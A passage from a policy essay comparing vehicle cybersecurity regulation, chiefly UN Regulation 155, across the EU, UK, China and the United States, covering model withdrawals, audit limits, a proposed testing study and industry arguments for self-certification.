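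Federal policy more broadly is moving towards fewer requirements. In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public which of its safety standards no longer serve a meaningful purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). In Congress, however, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 proposed a national requirement for safety cases, which would move the United States closer to the UN approach.

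A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 is the one major exception to the American preference for acting after sale. It bans certain vehicle technology linked to China or Russia, starting with software for connectivity and automated driving in model year 2027, followed by connectivity hardware in model year 2030. Like Ruter's bus tests in Norway, the rule addresses possible misuse by the maker, which Regulation 155 largely leaves out. But the ban depends on the technology's origin, regardless of how well it is protected.

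| | Who decides | When | Can weak security block the car? | Can the maker's misuse of personal data block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Approval authority | Before sale, with yearly reports afterwards | Yes | No |
| UK | Approval authority, plus the government for self-driving vehicles | Before use | Yes, where Regulation 155 applies | Mainly a matter for privacy law |
| China | Government authority | Before sale | Yes | Mainly a matter for data law |
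| United States | Manufacturer | Regulator can act after sale | Not in general, but the Commerce Department bans some Chinese and Russian technology | No, but the FTC can act later |

### What Regulation 155 has changed

The clearest effect so far is that manufacturers have stopped selling some models in Europe. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car in the EU in 2024, and Volkswagen dropped the Up and the Transporter 6.1. The companies cited the cybersecurity rules, and Volkswagen said a new electronic architecture for the Up would have cost too much. Porsche continued to sell the petrol Macan elsewhere, including in the United States.

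These withdrawals show that manufacturers took the requirement seriously, but they do not show that the withdrawn cars were dangerous. All four were old designs with few future sales to pay for a redesign. The withdrawals also did not protect people who already owned one of these cars, because the regulation controls the approval of new cars and does not require manufacturers to rebuild old ones.

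The regulation also had looser requirements for other old designs. If a manufacturer had not developed a model under an approved management system, and the model was first approved before July 2024, it could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. It could also replace a listed protection that was technically impossible to add. These exceptions still apply when an authority extends the original approval. Two new cars on sale at the same time can therefore both have approval under Regulation 155, although only one had to meet the full requirements.

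It is harder to tell whether approved cars are more secure. Most of the flaws that researchers have found are not evidence against the regulation, because it did not apply:

- The Jeep demonstration took place years before the regulation existed.
- The Kia flaw and the first of the two login-server break-ins concerned American systems, and the United States does not apply the regulation.
- China is not a party to the 1958 agreement, and its own security standard was not yet in force during the hacking contests of 2023 and 2024.
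- Australia, where the second login-server break-in took place, belongs to the agreement but does not issue type approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The Subaru flaw is a less clear case because it also exposed cars in Japan, which does apply the regulation, and some of those cars may have been approved under it.

The Volkswagen data exposure is the strongest candidate for a failure of Regulation 155. It lasted until November 2024, when new cars in the EU already needed approval under the regulation, and it involved a threat the regulation lists, the accidental sharing of data held on servers. But many of the 800,000 cars had probably been sold before the requirement applied to them. The case shows that a manufacturer subject to the regulation can still make a basic mistake with its servers, but we can't tell from it how many similar mistakes the regulation has prevented.

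The Norwegian bus test revealed a different limitation. The Yutong bus met the official requirements, but they did not cover possible attacks by its own maker.

Outsiders have little other information, because manufacturers send their yearly reports to the authorities and the authorities share approvals through a secure database. The regulation does not require anyone to publish how many applications the authorities refused, how many flaws they found or how many attacks manufacturers reported. Publishing these totals without naming models would let researchers see whether the regulation was working and would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

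Researchers could also study the regulation's effect directly by having skilled testers spend the same amount of time on cars that met the full requirements and on comparable cars approved under the lenient ones. The Chinese contests found about 12 flaws per model. If the regulation halved that to six, and individual models typically differed from their group's average by eight, a study with 28 models in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study would take around 112 person-months of work. At the contests' cost of roughly $8,000 per model, rewards and vehicle rental would add about $450,000, a modest sum for evidence about a regulation that covers millions of cars.

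### Do audits only check paperwork?

Researchers keep finding new ways to attack cars, so a fixed list of security tests would soon be out of date, unlike a fixed stopping distance in a brake test. This is a good reason to examine how a manufacturer works as well as what it has built. A manufacturer that monitors its cars and repairs flaws quickly is better prepared for new attacks than one that has only passed the current tests.

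A company can have excellent procedures and still produce an insecure car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating a company's processes does not establish a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the judgement of the people involved. It adds that third-party review does not solve this problem. The Alliance was writing about safety management for automated driving, but its criticism applies at least as well to security audits.

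Regulation 155 partly addresses the criticism by requiring a vehicle test, but testing only a sample of protections can miss many faults. If a model has 200 documented protections, one of them faulty, and the authority tests 20 at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of finding the faulty one. If five are faulty, it has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. Concentrating on the highest risks makes the authority more likely to find the most serious faults, and a manufacturer that knows some protections will be tested has a reason to describe them all honestly.

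The test samples only protections that the manufacturer has documented. Even a larger sample would not include a forgotten administration console with a default password, because nobody would have documented it as a protection. Finding it requires testers who look for ways in without relying on the manufacturer's list, as the French PRISSMA project proposed for critical components.

Adding more management systems would not close this gap either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed one for artificial intelligence in October 2026 that would regulate AI through company processes rather than technical requirements. One of its stated advantages is that updated models would not need new approval. That would speed up improvements but also leave more of the checking to the developer.

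Regulation 155 as written requires more than paperwork, since authorities must test a vehicle and refuse approval if the evidence is inadequate. The criticism that it is mere paperwork is largely fair for back-end servers, however, because an authority can meet its obligations there by reading documents.

### The case for self-certification

The Alliance, which represents most companies that make or sell cars in the United States, supported adopting the global rules for automated driving. But it opposed requiring an authority to review the safety case before a car is released.

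Its argument is partly legal. American safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car complies. A requirement to drive as well as a "competent and careful human driver" is not objective, because nobody has agreed on how to measure it. NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods for such standards do not yet exist. The agency also has no legal power to approve cars before sale.

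The Alliance also raises practical objections. It maintains that no country has the expertise to review safety cases in the depth the draft required, and notes that the draft set no deadline for decisions and no appeals procedure. Long reviews could delay safer cars, and extensive documentation could discourage manufacturers from improving their software. Small companies would find the costs hardest to bear. In the United States, lawyers could use a company's own safety analyses against it in court, which might make engineers less willing to write down their doubts.

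The Alliance wants NHTSA to audit documents and concentrate on monitoring cars after release. Monitoring after release has had some success. Fiat Chrysler issued a recall within days of the Jeep demonstration, although NHTSA had no security standard to enforce. Type approval did not prevent the exposure of Volkswagen's data.

These are good arguments against a slow review of an entire safety case, but they are much weaker against a security test before release. The expertise for such a test already exists, since contest teams found serious flaws in finished cars in about two weeks. A test of that length would hardly delay a model that takes years to develop. It would also produce specific, checkable findings, such as a server that accepts a default password. Such findings are closer to the objective evidence the Alliance wants than a judgement about a company's procedures is.

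Self-certification is also weakest on security, because manufacturers can only certify that a car meets existing standards, and there is no federal standard for cybersecurity. Monitoring after release works reasonably well for faults that appear a few at a time, because the first cases serve as a warning, but an attack on a whole fleet may give no warning. A regulator that starts investigating only when the cars enter service, as NHTSA did with Tesla's Cybercab, relies on nothing serious happening first.

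The United States could close much of this gap without adopting type approval. Congress or NHTSA could require manufacturers to have independent testers attack the car and its back-end systems, fix the serious flaws the testers find, and include the results in their declaration. The manufacturer would still certify its own car and remain responsible for it. NHTSA would not have to approve anything in advance, but could check the test report at any time and act against a company that had ignored the findings.
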